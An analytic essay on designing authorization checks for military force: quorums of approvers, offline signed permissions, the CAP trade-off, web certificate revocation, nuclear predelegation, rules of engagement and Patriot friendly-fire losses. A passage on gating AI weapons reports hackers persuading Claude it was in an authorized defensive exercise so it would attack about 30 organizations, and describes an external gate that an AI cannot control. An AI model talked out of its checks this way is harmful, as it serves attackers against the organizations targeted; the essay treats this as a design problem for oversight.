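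An outage is evidence that an order arriving during it is unauthorized, because usurpers may have arranged the outage. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one in ten of 10,000 orders to send armed drones into a city is unauthorized. If usurpers always arrange an outage, all 1,000 unauthorized orders arrive during one. If outages otherwise happen by accident 0.1% of the time, only nine of the 9,000 authorized orders arrive during one. An order that arrives during an outage is then about 99% likely to be unauthorized.

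Real emergencies weaken this inference, because an invader cuts communications too. If half of the proper orders also came during outages, 18% of the orders sent during outages would be unauthorized. That is still nearly double the usual rate, so failing closed would be better whenever an unauthorized order is more than 4.5 times as harmful as blocking a proper one, instead of nine times. Missile defence can have a looser rule, since a usurper gains almost nothing from a weapon that can only shoot down incoming warheads.

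## Designs that keep checks available

An authorization check that blocks action when it fails is tolerable only if it rarely fails, even when an enemy is trying to disable it. Designers can add spare approvers so the check still works when some are unavailable. They can also give weapons signed permissions that can be verified without a network. Both methods can also help a usurper, because spare approvers give him more people to corrupt and a signed permission can remain valid after he loses the right to use it.

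### Spare approvers

Suppose each of n approvers is reachable with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of them are reachable is given by the binomial formula,

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. If p is 95% and the rule requires three of three, the chance is 0.95³, or 85.7%, so about one order in seven would get stuck. If any three of five are enough, the formula adds up the chances that five, four or three of them are reachable:

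0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 10 × 0.95³ × 0.05² ≈ 99.9%.

The same formula gives the risk that a usurper captures the check by bribing, threatening or winning over enough approvers. If he has a 5% chance of capturing each one, he has about a 0.01% chance of capturing all three when there are three approvers, and a 0.12% chance of capturing at least three when there are five. The two spare approvers make the check about 120 times less likely to fail and about nine times more likely to be captured.

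| Approvals needed | Chance that enough approvers are reachable | Chance that a usurper captures enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.997% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 7 | 99.6% | 0.0006% |

Requiring four of five approvers is better than requiring three of three in both columns, and by the earlier formula for waiting times it is also faster. A government can therefore make a check both more available and harder to capture by adding approvers and raising the number of required approvals together. It may struggle to find enough people, because each approver needs a security clearance and some knowledge of the operations, and must be reachable at night.

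All these figures assume independence, which is often false. A power cut or a jammed phone network can disconnect every approver at once. If there is a 1% chance of such an outage, no quorum can be available more than 99% of the time, however many people are on the list. Capture can also have a shared cause. If there is a 1% chance that a leader has filled every post with loyalists, his chance of capturing three of five rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring four of five would barely help, because a leader who had filled every post would control all five.

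The choice of approvers can matter more than the number. A minister in the capital, a judge in another city and a senior opposition legislator are unlikely to lose phone contact in the same attack, and no single person appointed all three.

### When the prime minister is missing

Until recently, one person's illness could prevent Britain from approving a warrant to intercept the communications of a member of Parliament. Such a warrant normally requires a Secretary of State (a senior minister) to decide to issue it, a serving or former senior judge to review the decision, and the prime minister to agree. Any of several judges can do the review, but the law made no provision for a deputy to act for the prime minister. When Boris Johnson went into hospital with Covid in 2020, nobody could give the third approval, as Scott (2024) recounts in *Spying on Parliamentarians*.

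The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* now lets the prime minister designate up to five Secretaries of State as alternative approvers. One of them may make the decision when a Secretary of State or senior official considers it urgent and the prime minister is incapacitated or has no access to secure communications. The minister issuing the warrant can't also approve it in the prime minister's place. Another section of the act applies the same rule to warrants to hack lawmakers' devices.

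The government's *Interception of communications code of practice* advises a new prime minister to choose the alternative approvers on the first day in office and agree on a way to decide which of them acts, such as a rota. Each approver needs a briefing on how warrants work. An approver who moves from home secretary to foreign secretary, for example, needs a new appointment. Officials must tell the prime minister about any decision an alternative approver makes as soon as they reasonably can. Any quorum needs similar rules, because an alternative approver can't help in an emergency if he has never seen a warrant or has lost his authority in a reshuffle.

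The British rule is safer than the one in the earlier example, which let a president bypass the cabinet by cutting off its phones for half an hour, because someone who cuts off the prime minister still has to persuade a minister whom the prime minister chose. However, the code also lets ministers issue urgent warrants before a judge approves them, with a review within three working days. Alternative approvers act only in urgent cases, so two ministers from the same government could sometimes start the surveillance before any judge had seen the warrant.

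The rule is much weaker against the prime minister. The alternative approvers are all his own ministers, and he can revoke their designations at any time. Scott points out that the law doesn't oblige him to designate anyone. The law also leaves out conflicts of interest, although Lord Anderson, whose 2023 review prompted the change, had recommended including them. The government replied that a prime minister with a conflict of interest is technically still able to decide. Anderson objected that this gives prime ministers an effective veto over the interception of their own communications.

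### Permissions that work offline

A unit that can't contact any approver, including the spares, has to carry its permission with it. The approving body signs a message stating who may do what, where and until when. The weapon stores that body's public key, so it can verify the signature without a connection.

The expiry time matters because nobody can tell a disconnected weapon that its permission has been withdrawn. Suppose each permission lasts 24 hours and the weapon fetches a new one every hour. When the link fails, its latest permission is at most an hour old, so the weapon can keep working for at least 23 hours. But if the approving body withdraws the authority just after issuing a permission, a disconnected weapon can keep using that permission for up to 24 hours.

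A permission that lasts L hours and is renewed every R hours remains valid through any outage of up to L − R hours, but it can also remain usable for up to L hours after it is withdrawn. Lengthening L by an hour adds an hour of protection against outages and an hour in which a dismissed commander might still give orders.

A permission valid for 24 hours would have lasted through the 14 hours in which Amazon's customers had trouble starting new servers, but not through the 11 days that Ukraine spent without its register of powers of attorney. In Seoul, 24 hours would have been much too long. If armed drones had carried a 24-hour permission signed at 22:30, just after President Yoon declared martial law, any that lost contact could have kept using it for more than 21 hours after the National Assembly voted to lift martial law.

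A missile defence battery could reasonably hold a permission for 30 days, since a government will rarely need to withdraw it quickly. Drones over the country's own cities might hold a permission that lasts an hour and is renewed every ten minutes. They would fly home if it ran out. An enemy could ground them by jamming the renewals for an hour, but the government could still send human troops.

Somebody also has to decide whether to renew short-lived permissions. If a server renews them automatically, whoever controls the server can keep renewing them after the cabinet has withdrawn its approval. If people approve every renewal, they may soon start approving requests without reading them, as programmers do with Claude Code. A reasonable compromise is for a quorum to approve a whole operation for, say, 12 hours, and for software to issue the short-lived permissions within that time. Each of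 several approvers should be able to stop the software alone, so that a usurper has to control all of them to keep it running.

The scheme can fail in two ways. A weapon needs a trustworthy clock, because an attacker who sets it back can revive an expired permission. Quantity limits are also hard to enforce offline. If a permission allows 10 strikes and two disconnected groups of drones each hold a copy, they could carry out 20 between them. The approving body can prevent this by giving each group a separate permission for five, but then a group that needs six can't borrow one from the other.

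### The Gilbert–Lynch theorem

Better engineering can't completely remove the conflict between surviving outages and withdrawing permissions quickly. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service can't guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of a divided network all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. The result is widely known as the CAP theorem. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that researchers already knew of the trade-off in the 1970s.

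In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch call a service consistent if every answer is correct, as though one central computer were handling all requests in order. They call it available if every request eventually gets an answer, which is a looser meaning than the share of time in which a check can be completed. According to the theorem, if messages can be lost, no service that lets users read and change a shared record can guarantee both consistency and availability.

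The proof applies to a military register as well as to a website. Suppose one server in the capital and another at a remote base both record who commands a brigade, and an enemy cuts the cable between them. A weapon then queries the base's server to check whether General A is still in command. The server in the capital may have recorded his dismissal a minute ago, or it may have recorded that he stays. The base's server has received the same messages in either case, so it can't determine which happened, no matter how long it waits. It must either risk giving a wrong answer or never answer, which would make it unavailable.

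The system therefore has to fail closed or risk acting on old information. The same problem can arise when the cable is intact but slow, because the base can't distinguish a late message from a lost one. *Proving PACELC* deals with a related delay, the time it takes to keep copies consistent even on a reliable network. In Google's Zanzibar, lookups that need fresh data are slower for this reason.

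The theorem doesn't apply to every part of a check. Gilbert and Lynch exclude services that need no coordination, such as one that returns the digits of pi. Verifying a signature and an expiry time is similar, so a weapon with a good clock can always do it correctly on its own. But it can't check on its own whether anyone has withdrawn the permission since it was issued. A 24-hour permission avoids this problem because the weapon only has to verify that the authority was valid at some time in the past day.

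Gilbert and Lynch also describe systems whose designers make different choices for different parts. The designers of a military system could do the same, requiring current permission from the capital before drones are sent into a city but letting missile defences rely on permission granted a month earlier.

Requiring approval from a majority also prevents conflicting orders when the network is divided. Suppose an attack splits five approvers into a group of two and a group of three. If two approvals are enough, one group could order a strike while the other orders a ceasefire, and both orders would pass the check. If three are required, only the larger group can act.

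### The precedent of web certificates

Browser makers have tried both live checks and expiring permissions on a huge scale. If someone steals a website's secret key, the company that issued the site's certificate can revoke the certificate. For years, most browsers checked the issuer's server for a revocation before trusting the site.

These status checks mostly failed open. ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) describes a test in which a blogger who worked on Google's Chrome browser made every check return an error. Internet Explorer and Safari loaded the sites without a warning, Firefox only removed a badge that certain sites display, and Chrome on Windows showed a warning that most people would probably have ignored.

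The browser makers had good reasons for this. A hotel's Wi-Fi login page often blocks all other sites, including the issuer's, and an outage at a large issuer could have made much of the web unreachable. But an attacker who can impersonate a website on a café's network can usually block the status check too. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), the same blogger compared the checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks were also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. When Google's own status service later failed, a blogger at agwa.name expected very little practical effect, because nearly all software would ignore the failure.

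Chrome's developers decided to send browsers a list of the most important certificate revocations instead of relying on live checks. An attacker can block the list, but he has to keep blocking it from the moment of the revocation, whereas he could defeat a live check by blocking it only during the attack. An army could broadcast a list of withdrawn permissions in the same way. If weapons also stopped accepting permissions after, for example, six hours without a new list, jamming could delay a withdrawal by no more than six hours.

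The 2011 post proposed the simpler solution of making certificates last only a few days and not checking their status. An issuer could then revoke a certificate by not renewing it, and nobody would notice if the issuer's servers were down for six hours.

In April 2025, certificate issuers and browser makers voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate from 398 days to 47, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). All four browser makers and 25 issuers voted in favour, and five issuers abstained. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. The ballot's supporters argued that revocation depends on several parties who often fail to act promptly, while browsers' enforcement of expiry dates is "incredibly reliable".

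Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, went further and switched off its live status service in August 2025. Traffic had peaked earlier that year at about 340 billion requests a month. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason, because each request revealed to the issuer which site somebody was visiting. Let's Encrypt still publishes lists of revoked certificates. In January 2026 it began offering all its users certificates that last 160 hours, as McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. According to Let's Encrypt's parent organization, ISRG, these certificates don't include an address for checking whether they have been revoked.

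This is good evidence that expiry works better than live checks when connections are unreliable and there are too many users to coordinate. It is weaker evidence for very short lifetimes, because few sites use them yet. The six-day certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* reported in July 2026 that the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days. Shorter lifetimes also leave less time to fix a failed renewal. If a site renews a 160-hour certificate every 80 hours, a fault in the renewal software could take the site offline in as little as 80 hours.

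Expiry also does little to stop an intruder who controls the signing servers, as one did at DigiNotar, because the intruder can sign new certificates with later dates. Browsers are usually online and can collect new lists and certificates every day, but a unit under heavy jamming may have no contact for weeks. It needs either permissions that last longer than a website's certificates or a physical way to receive new permissions.

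### Weapons that are out of contact

American defence guidance leaves much of this choice to the designers of each system. The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) names availability as a security objective because AI can give troops timely information. It says that confidentiality and integrity are often the primary objectives, and that the right balance depends on the system's mission. The guide says it does not cover how AI should work with zero trust, an approach in which a network verifies every access request, including those from inside it. Designers therefore need other guidance on how to apply zero trust to a unit that has lost contact with the servers that verify requests.

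Before a weapon goes out of contact, its commanders need to know that nobody has removed or altered its authorization check. Hardware attestation can help. Anand Kashyap, head of the security company Fortanix, explained how it works in a commentary for Federal News Network. Some processors have a protected area whose contents even an administrator with full access can't read. The chip can report exactly which software is running there and sign the report with a built-in key. Another computer verifies the report before releasing any secret data or keys.

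A command server could issue a 24-hour permission to fire only to weapons that reported running the approved checking software. If an administrator secretly replaced that software on a drone, the drone couldn't get permission to fire. This is useful against a coup because the usurper's technicians might have full access to the weapons.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't establish that its rules are lawful. Whoever decides which versions are acceptable could approve one with no authorization check, so that decision should require a quorum too. Kashyap, whose company has a commercial interest in the technology, says nobody can forge a report "at the software level". That qualification matters for weapons because an enemy who captures a drone can attack the chip itself.

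### A gate outside the AI model

A check inside an AI model can also fail if someone talks the model out of it. The hackers who used Claude against about 30 organizations in 2025 persuaded it that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, used this case in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute to argue that a separate mechanism should decide whether an AI may act.

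In Oktenli's design, the AI proposes an action, and a gate between the AI and the weapon allows it, refers it to a human, holds it or aborts it. Ideally, the gate relies on hardware that the AI can't control. The gate can let the AI reposition a drone or collect more sensor data without asking anyone, but a strike that might do irreversible harm needs a human's approval. The gate holds a high-stakes action for a limited time and aborts it if authorization doesn't arrive by then.

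Moving the check out of the model is an improvement because a gate that only verifies signatures can't be swayed by a persuasive argument. But the gate may still depend on the AI for its facts. If the AI reports that a target is an arms depot when it is a parliament, the gate might accept a permission to strike depots. The gate needs its own source of information, such as a map and an independent position reading.

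Oktenli also warns that an AI can do serious harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. The gate would stop such a series if the last step were a missile launch, but stealing a ministry's files may involve no obviously high-stakes step. The article doesn't explain how the gate would detect that kind of series.

The published tests cover a related design that restricts a vehicle's freedom to act when its sensors seem untrustworthy. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reports that 3.4% of the vehicle's actions were unsafe in 350 simulated runs, compared with 42.3% for a system that switched autonomy on or off at a threshold. Oktenli had not yet validated the design on hardware and proposed 75 runs with a small rover built from $484 of parts. These results concern faulty or deceived sensors, so they provide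 little evidence about unauthorized orders. Oktenli has also filed provisional patents on the designs.

The rule of aborting when permission is missing suits the drones in the city better than missile defence. If a missile battery's gate had to request permission by satellite, an attacker would have a reason to jam the link just before launching. When the battery already carries a signed 30-day permission, the gate can verify it locally, so jamming the link that day would not block the check.

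## Authority granted in advance

A missile battery with a signed 30-day permission acts on pre-delegated authority. The government has approved a class of targets in advance, and the battery's software only has to check whether the object on its radar belongs to that class.

The document that grants the authority is a mandate. How well it restrains anyone depends on how precisely its authors wrote the conditions.

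### The parts of a mandate

Suppose a cabinet authorizes the use of armed drones to defend the parliament building against an armed attack. A president who wanted to use them against the legislators would look for loose wording in the authorization.

| Part | Tight version | What a loose version allows |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attackers are shooting at the building's guards | "A threat to order" could mean a protest |
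| Permitted targets | People firing weapons at the guards | Strikes on unarmed demonstrators or legislators |
| Area | The parliament grounds | Strikes on an opposition party's offices |
| Number of uses | Ten strikes | A long campaign under one approval |
| Expiry | One hour, unless the cabinet renews it | Strikes after the emergency has ended |
| Recall | Any one of five named people can cancel it | A mistaken operation continues until expiry |
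| Reporting | Full records go to the legislature and a court within an hour | Nobody outside the chain of command learns of a breach |

Software can enforce the limits on area, number and expiry with a position reading, a counter and a clock. Recalling the authority requires a working communications link. The trigger and the permitted targets are the hardest to enforce, because they depend on sensors or people correctly identifying what is present.

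### Eisenhower's nuclear instructions

During the Cold War, American commanders had advance permission to use nuclear weapons without asking the president. Dwight Eisenhower first granted this permission in the mid-1950s for the air defence of the United States, and in late 1959 he approved much broader instructions. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) published the first documents confirming the practice. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the instructions themselves, with parts still classified.

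The authority went to the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. They could use it only when they lacked the time or means to contact higher authorities. They also had to be responding to a large attack by "Sino-Soviet forces", such as missiles launched at the United States from a submarine, an attack on a major American force, or a nuclear attack on the country itself. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or whoever was acting in his place.

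Commanders' individual orders added further conditions. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, one clause applied only if officers had authenticated a nuclear attack through procedures the president had approved and couldn't reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to respect agreements with allies when firing from their territory and to warn his crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. A 1957 draft, summarized in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to "necessary" weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president.

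These orders covered most parts of a mandate, but they loosely defined when commanders could use nuclear weapons. They mostly didn't distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the European commander could have started a nuclear war on his own authority.

Eisenhower worried about this kind of problem and repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". At a meeting in June 1958 he thought giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders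 would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

He accepted the risk because an attack might cut off or kill the people entitled to give the order, and because he believed that Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction. But secrecy weakened the mandate. It removed the deterrent value of delegation, because the Soviet Union was not supposed to know that local commanders could respond, and it kept the public from objecting to the terms. Historians first wrote about the instructions in the early 1980s.

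No commander used the authority, but no attack met the conditions either, so this history can't show how well the wording would have worked.

### Rules of engagement and self-defence

Ordinary troops also act on advance permission. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when troops may use force, against whom and with what. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* explains how American commanders produce them. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signs standing rules for operations abroad, which define terms such as "hostile act" and "hostile intent". The headquarters for each region then adapts them. Lawyers, planners and often weapons experts draft the text, and the commander approves it. Up to nine lower levels may add detail before a soldier gets the rules on a pocket-sized card.

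Each set of rules has to stay within the limits of the one above it, so a captain can't permit what a general has withheld. A commander who needs more can ask for "supplemental measures", such as permission to use a particular weapon.

The rule for self-defence is much looser. An American commander may defend a unit against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent without asking permission. As a mandate, this right has a trigger but no fixed area, number of uses or expiry date. Soldiers under threat might break a stricter rule anyway, as the Iranian operator did over Tehran. But with so few limits, whether opening fire is a mistake depends almost entirely on whether the threat is real.

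### Automatic air defence

Some air defence systems put the mandate into software. Aegis, which connects an American warship's radars to its missiles, lets officers set conditions such as a target's speed, height and direction. In its most automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets those conditions, though an officer can stop it by turning a key, as Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None*. The captain approves the conditions and, as with the Phalanx gun, decides when to activate them. The mandate ends when the crew switches the mode off.

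The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials' approval for most new autonomous weapons. It exempts those that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against very fast or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The exemption is sensible if the weapons can distinguish missiles from crewed aircraft.

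### The Patriot losses of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriots were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But the self-defence rules also let them fire at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, and the battery's computer classified the Tornado as one.

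The crew had about a minute to decide and followed the rules. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the rules were not robust enough. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than just the ones Iraq was known to have, and a jet coming in to land met those criteria.

Another safeguard was a transponder, a radio on the jet that should have answered a coded query from the battery. It had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the jet's crew didn't know about. The battery couldn't try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used because nobody had loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace. The inquiry thought that if they had waited,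 the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

The battery's computer counted the lack of a reply as a sign that the object was hostile, so a broken radio made it easier to get permission to fire. The Tornado was descending, so the rule suggested earlier for the Tehran launcher, to fire only at fast objects that aren't climbing, would not have saved it.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot, after two batteries mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. This case is therefore weaker evidence about the rules themselves.

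*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriots fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine of them against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those nine to be successes and the other a probable success, and none of the ballistic missiles did any damage. The mandate served its main purpose well, but the other two engagements, 18% of the total, were against friendly aircraft.

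That rate is high mainly because there were so few enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions and the Patriots shot down one in 20,500, but nearly a fifth of Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had still shot down two friendly aircraft, the share would have been 0.2%. The Board considered the largely automatic procedure necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war, and it recommended more control by operators. A mandate could allow automatic fire during a heavy attack and require operator control at other times.

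Hawley, an Army researcher, traced the losses to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't include this information. The Patriot force instead taught "trusting the system without question". As engineers added automation over some 25 years, the crews went from operating the system to supervising it. The software gained authority in practice without anyone formally deciding to give it more, and the Army didn't adjust its procedures and training to the crews' new role.

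Misidentification is still a problem with or without automation. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one American F/A-18 and fired at another, which landed safely, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). CENTCOM at first blamed air defences, but later reports in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot.

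### Wider authority against drones

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed guidance in December 2025 that gave American base commanders more authority to counter drones, and the Pentagon announced it in January 2026. Previously, commanders could engage a drone only inside the base's fence line (Breaking Defense, 2026). Military installations reported 230 drone incidents in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the following year, according to Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Expands U.S. Base Commanders' Authority to Counter Drone Threats* (2026).

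The Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* lists the changes Hegseth made. He removed the fence-line limit. Unauthorized surveillance of a protected site now counts as a threat, and a commander may judge whether a drone is a threat from the "totality of circumstances". The civilian heads of the armed services can now designate which sites get protection, and can delegate that power to their service chiefs.

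Each change has a good reason, since a drone can film a base or start an attack from outside the fence. But people can disagree more easily about the totality of circumstances than about whether a drone has crossed a fence, which anyone can check on a map. Commanders had 60 days to write local procedures, which may have restored some precision.

On 25 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) quotes a joint statement that called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. The shot may therefore have been permissible under the old rules too. As with the Tornado, the military had authority to fire at threats but misidentified the target, though this time nobody died because the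 aircraft had no crew on board.

Two weeks earlier, the border agency had itself fired an anti-drone laser near El Paso without coordinating with the FAA, which closed the airspace over the city for several hours. Reuters (2026) reported that Senator Tammy Duckworth had asked three inspectors general to investigate the use of the lasers.

Hegseth has since made counter-drone equipment easier to approve. A memorandum he signed in September requires officials to treat delays as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). They must also give written reasons for any refusal, and an applicant who waits more than 30 days notifies Hegseth's office, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). These rules discourage needless obstruction, but they also make approval the easier choice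 for a busy official. As an outside check, the FAA still reviews the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace under a November agreement between five departments (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

### A mandate for the 90-second intercept

A mandate for the missile defence case could be short. All the numbers below are assumptions for illustration.

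1. Trigger: at least two of three independent sensors track the same object and predict that it will hit the country.
2. Permitted targets: uncrewed objects moving faster than 1,500 metres a second. Rockets and spacecraft on a signed list of expected flights are exempt.
3. Area: interceptions must take place more than 20 kilometres up, well above airliners.
4. Number of uses: two interceptors for each object, and 40 in total.
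5. Expiry: 30 days after signature.
6. Recall: any one of five approvers, or the officer on watch, can suspend the mandate.
7. Reporting: sensor records go to the cabinet and a legislative committee within an hour of any launch.
8. Failures: if fewer than two sensors agree, the weapon holds its fire. If it loses contact with the capital, it can keep firing until the mandate expires.

The weapon can check the signature, date, speed and predicted path itself, well within the available slack. The speed limit would exclude both jets lost in 2003, if the sensors measured speed correctly. It would not exclude a crewed spacecraft returning from orbit at nearly 8,000 metres a second, so the mandate needs a list of expected flights.

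The trigger requires two of three sensors to agree because missed missiles and false alarms both matter. Suppose each sensor detects a real missile 95% of the time and mistakes a harmless object for one 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. Requiring two of two would cut false alarms to one in a million harmless objects but miss almost 10% of real missiles. Requiring two of three would miss about 0.7%, with about three false alarms in a million. The sensors must be of different types for this to work, since three identical radars might all make the same mistake.

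The limit of 40 interceptors is harder to justify. It covers 20 incoming objects, and an enemy could use it up with decoys. The system could request more from the approvers after the first 20 launches, but the attack might have cut the link to them by then. Since interceptors are of little use to a usurper, the government could reasonably set the limit much higher.

### Clear rules and hurried calls

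There is a good military case that a mandate like this restrains force better than approval by phone during an attack. An approver on the phone hears a few sentences, has no time to consult a lawyer and may feel unable to refuse. The officers who held back Vice President Cheney's order on 11 September 2001 were unsure how pilots should identify a hijacked airliner and when they should fire. Rules written a year earlier could have specified both.

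Clear rules can also make forces more willing to act. The Pentagon's inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left bases exposed to drones, according to Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months*. Hegseth, however, told generals that he wanted no more "overbearing rules of engagement", just common sense and more authority for the troops. But Just Security argues that rules help operations succeed, and cites Admiral William McRaven, who insisted that troops follow them even on missions like the raid he oversaw that killed Osama bin Laden.

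Written conditions also make mistakes easier to investigate. The British inquiry could identify which criteria had been too broad because they were programmed into the Patriot. After a hurried call for authorization, investigators may have only the two speakers' memories of what was said.

A mandate works only for situations that the people who wrote it foresaw, so it suits narrow classes of target, such as incoming missiles, much better than operations in a city.

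### Who may write the mandate

If a leader can write mandates alone, the check at the moment of action tests only whether his forces are following his instructions. A president who wanted armed drones in the capital could sign a mandate for them, and every drone would pass the check because his signature would be valid.

In the American examples, the executive branch writes most of the terms. Eisenhower approved the nuclear instructions himself. Congress set outer limits on the counter-drone authority, but the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* (2017) lets the defense secretary define what counts as a "threat" in consultation with the transportation secretary, and the president can remove either of them.

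President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that a hasty revision could weaken safeguards in the current directive, which requires weapons to operate in a limited area and allow for termination, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The yearly reviews could tighten or loosen the rules, but the Pentagon would be reviewing its own mandate.

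A safer arrangement would let one approver narrow or suspend a mandate but require a quorum from several institutions to issue or widen it. Changing a definition should count as widening the mandate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse terms such as "operator-supervised". An official who broadened that term could exempt more weapons from senior review without changing the exemption itself.

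Renewing an advance authorization requires the same quorum as granting it. Approvers would have more reason to read each 30-day renewal request if it listed every use of the authority since the previous request.

Requiring a quorum for every local order would be too slow, but software could use the nested structure of rules of engagement. A weapon would accept a general's mandate only if it fell within the quorum's signed mandate, with a smaller area, an earlier expiry and a share of the permitted uses. This test works for maps, dates and counts but not for vague terms, because software can't reliably determine whether one officer's version of "hostile intent" is narrower than another's.

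## Moving strike and cyber authority down the chain of command

A government can also speed up approvals by letting lower-ranking officials give them. Since 2013, American presidents have rewritten the approval rules for strikes outside war zones four times, tightening them twice and loosening them twice. They have made similar changes to the rules for cyber operations. The authority stayed within the executive branch throughout, so this history is evidence about the effects of requiring fewer officials to agree, but not about the effects of requiring approval from a court or legislature.

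### The chain of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 and 2012, the military's Joint Special Operations Command hunted suspected terrorists in Yemen and Somalia. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, which is based on a leaked Pentagon study, describes how the command got permission to strike. Analysts compiled a file on a named person, which went up through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defense secretary and the National Security Council's committees to President Obama. If he approved the target, the force had 60 days to strike. Before striking, the force also needed agreement from the regional command, the American ambassador and the CIA station chief, and it was supposed to get the host government's too. A slide summed up the rule as "One Disagrees = STOP". CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that there were seven decision makers, including the president.

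Adam Klein, a lawyer who thought the leak showed a careful process, noted in *A Response to the “Drone Papers”* (2015) that approval in the study took 79 days on average, or 58 without the slowest case, and never less than 27. If those averages cover the 20 proposals that officials approved, the slowest took about 16 months. Officials turned down another four. Seven people who each independently block 2.6% of proposals will together block about one in six, so the four rejections don't mean that any official was especially strict.

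The 79 days needed for approval added about 4% to the average of six years that analysts had already spent gathering intelligence on each target. This slow part of the process also came before anyone had located the target on a particular day, so the 79 days were the time needed to get a mandate, not the wait before each shot.

The 60-day expiry was a worse problem. A former special operations officer told The Intercept that if permission ran out, analysts had to rebuild the case from the start, which could create pressure to shoot before then. A 60-day permission that takes 79 days to get will expire before it can be renewed, unless renewals are much quicker than first approvals.

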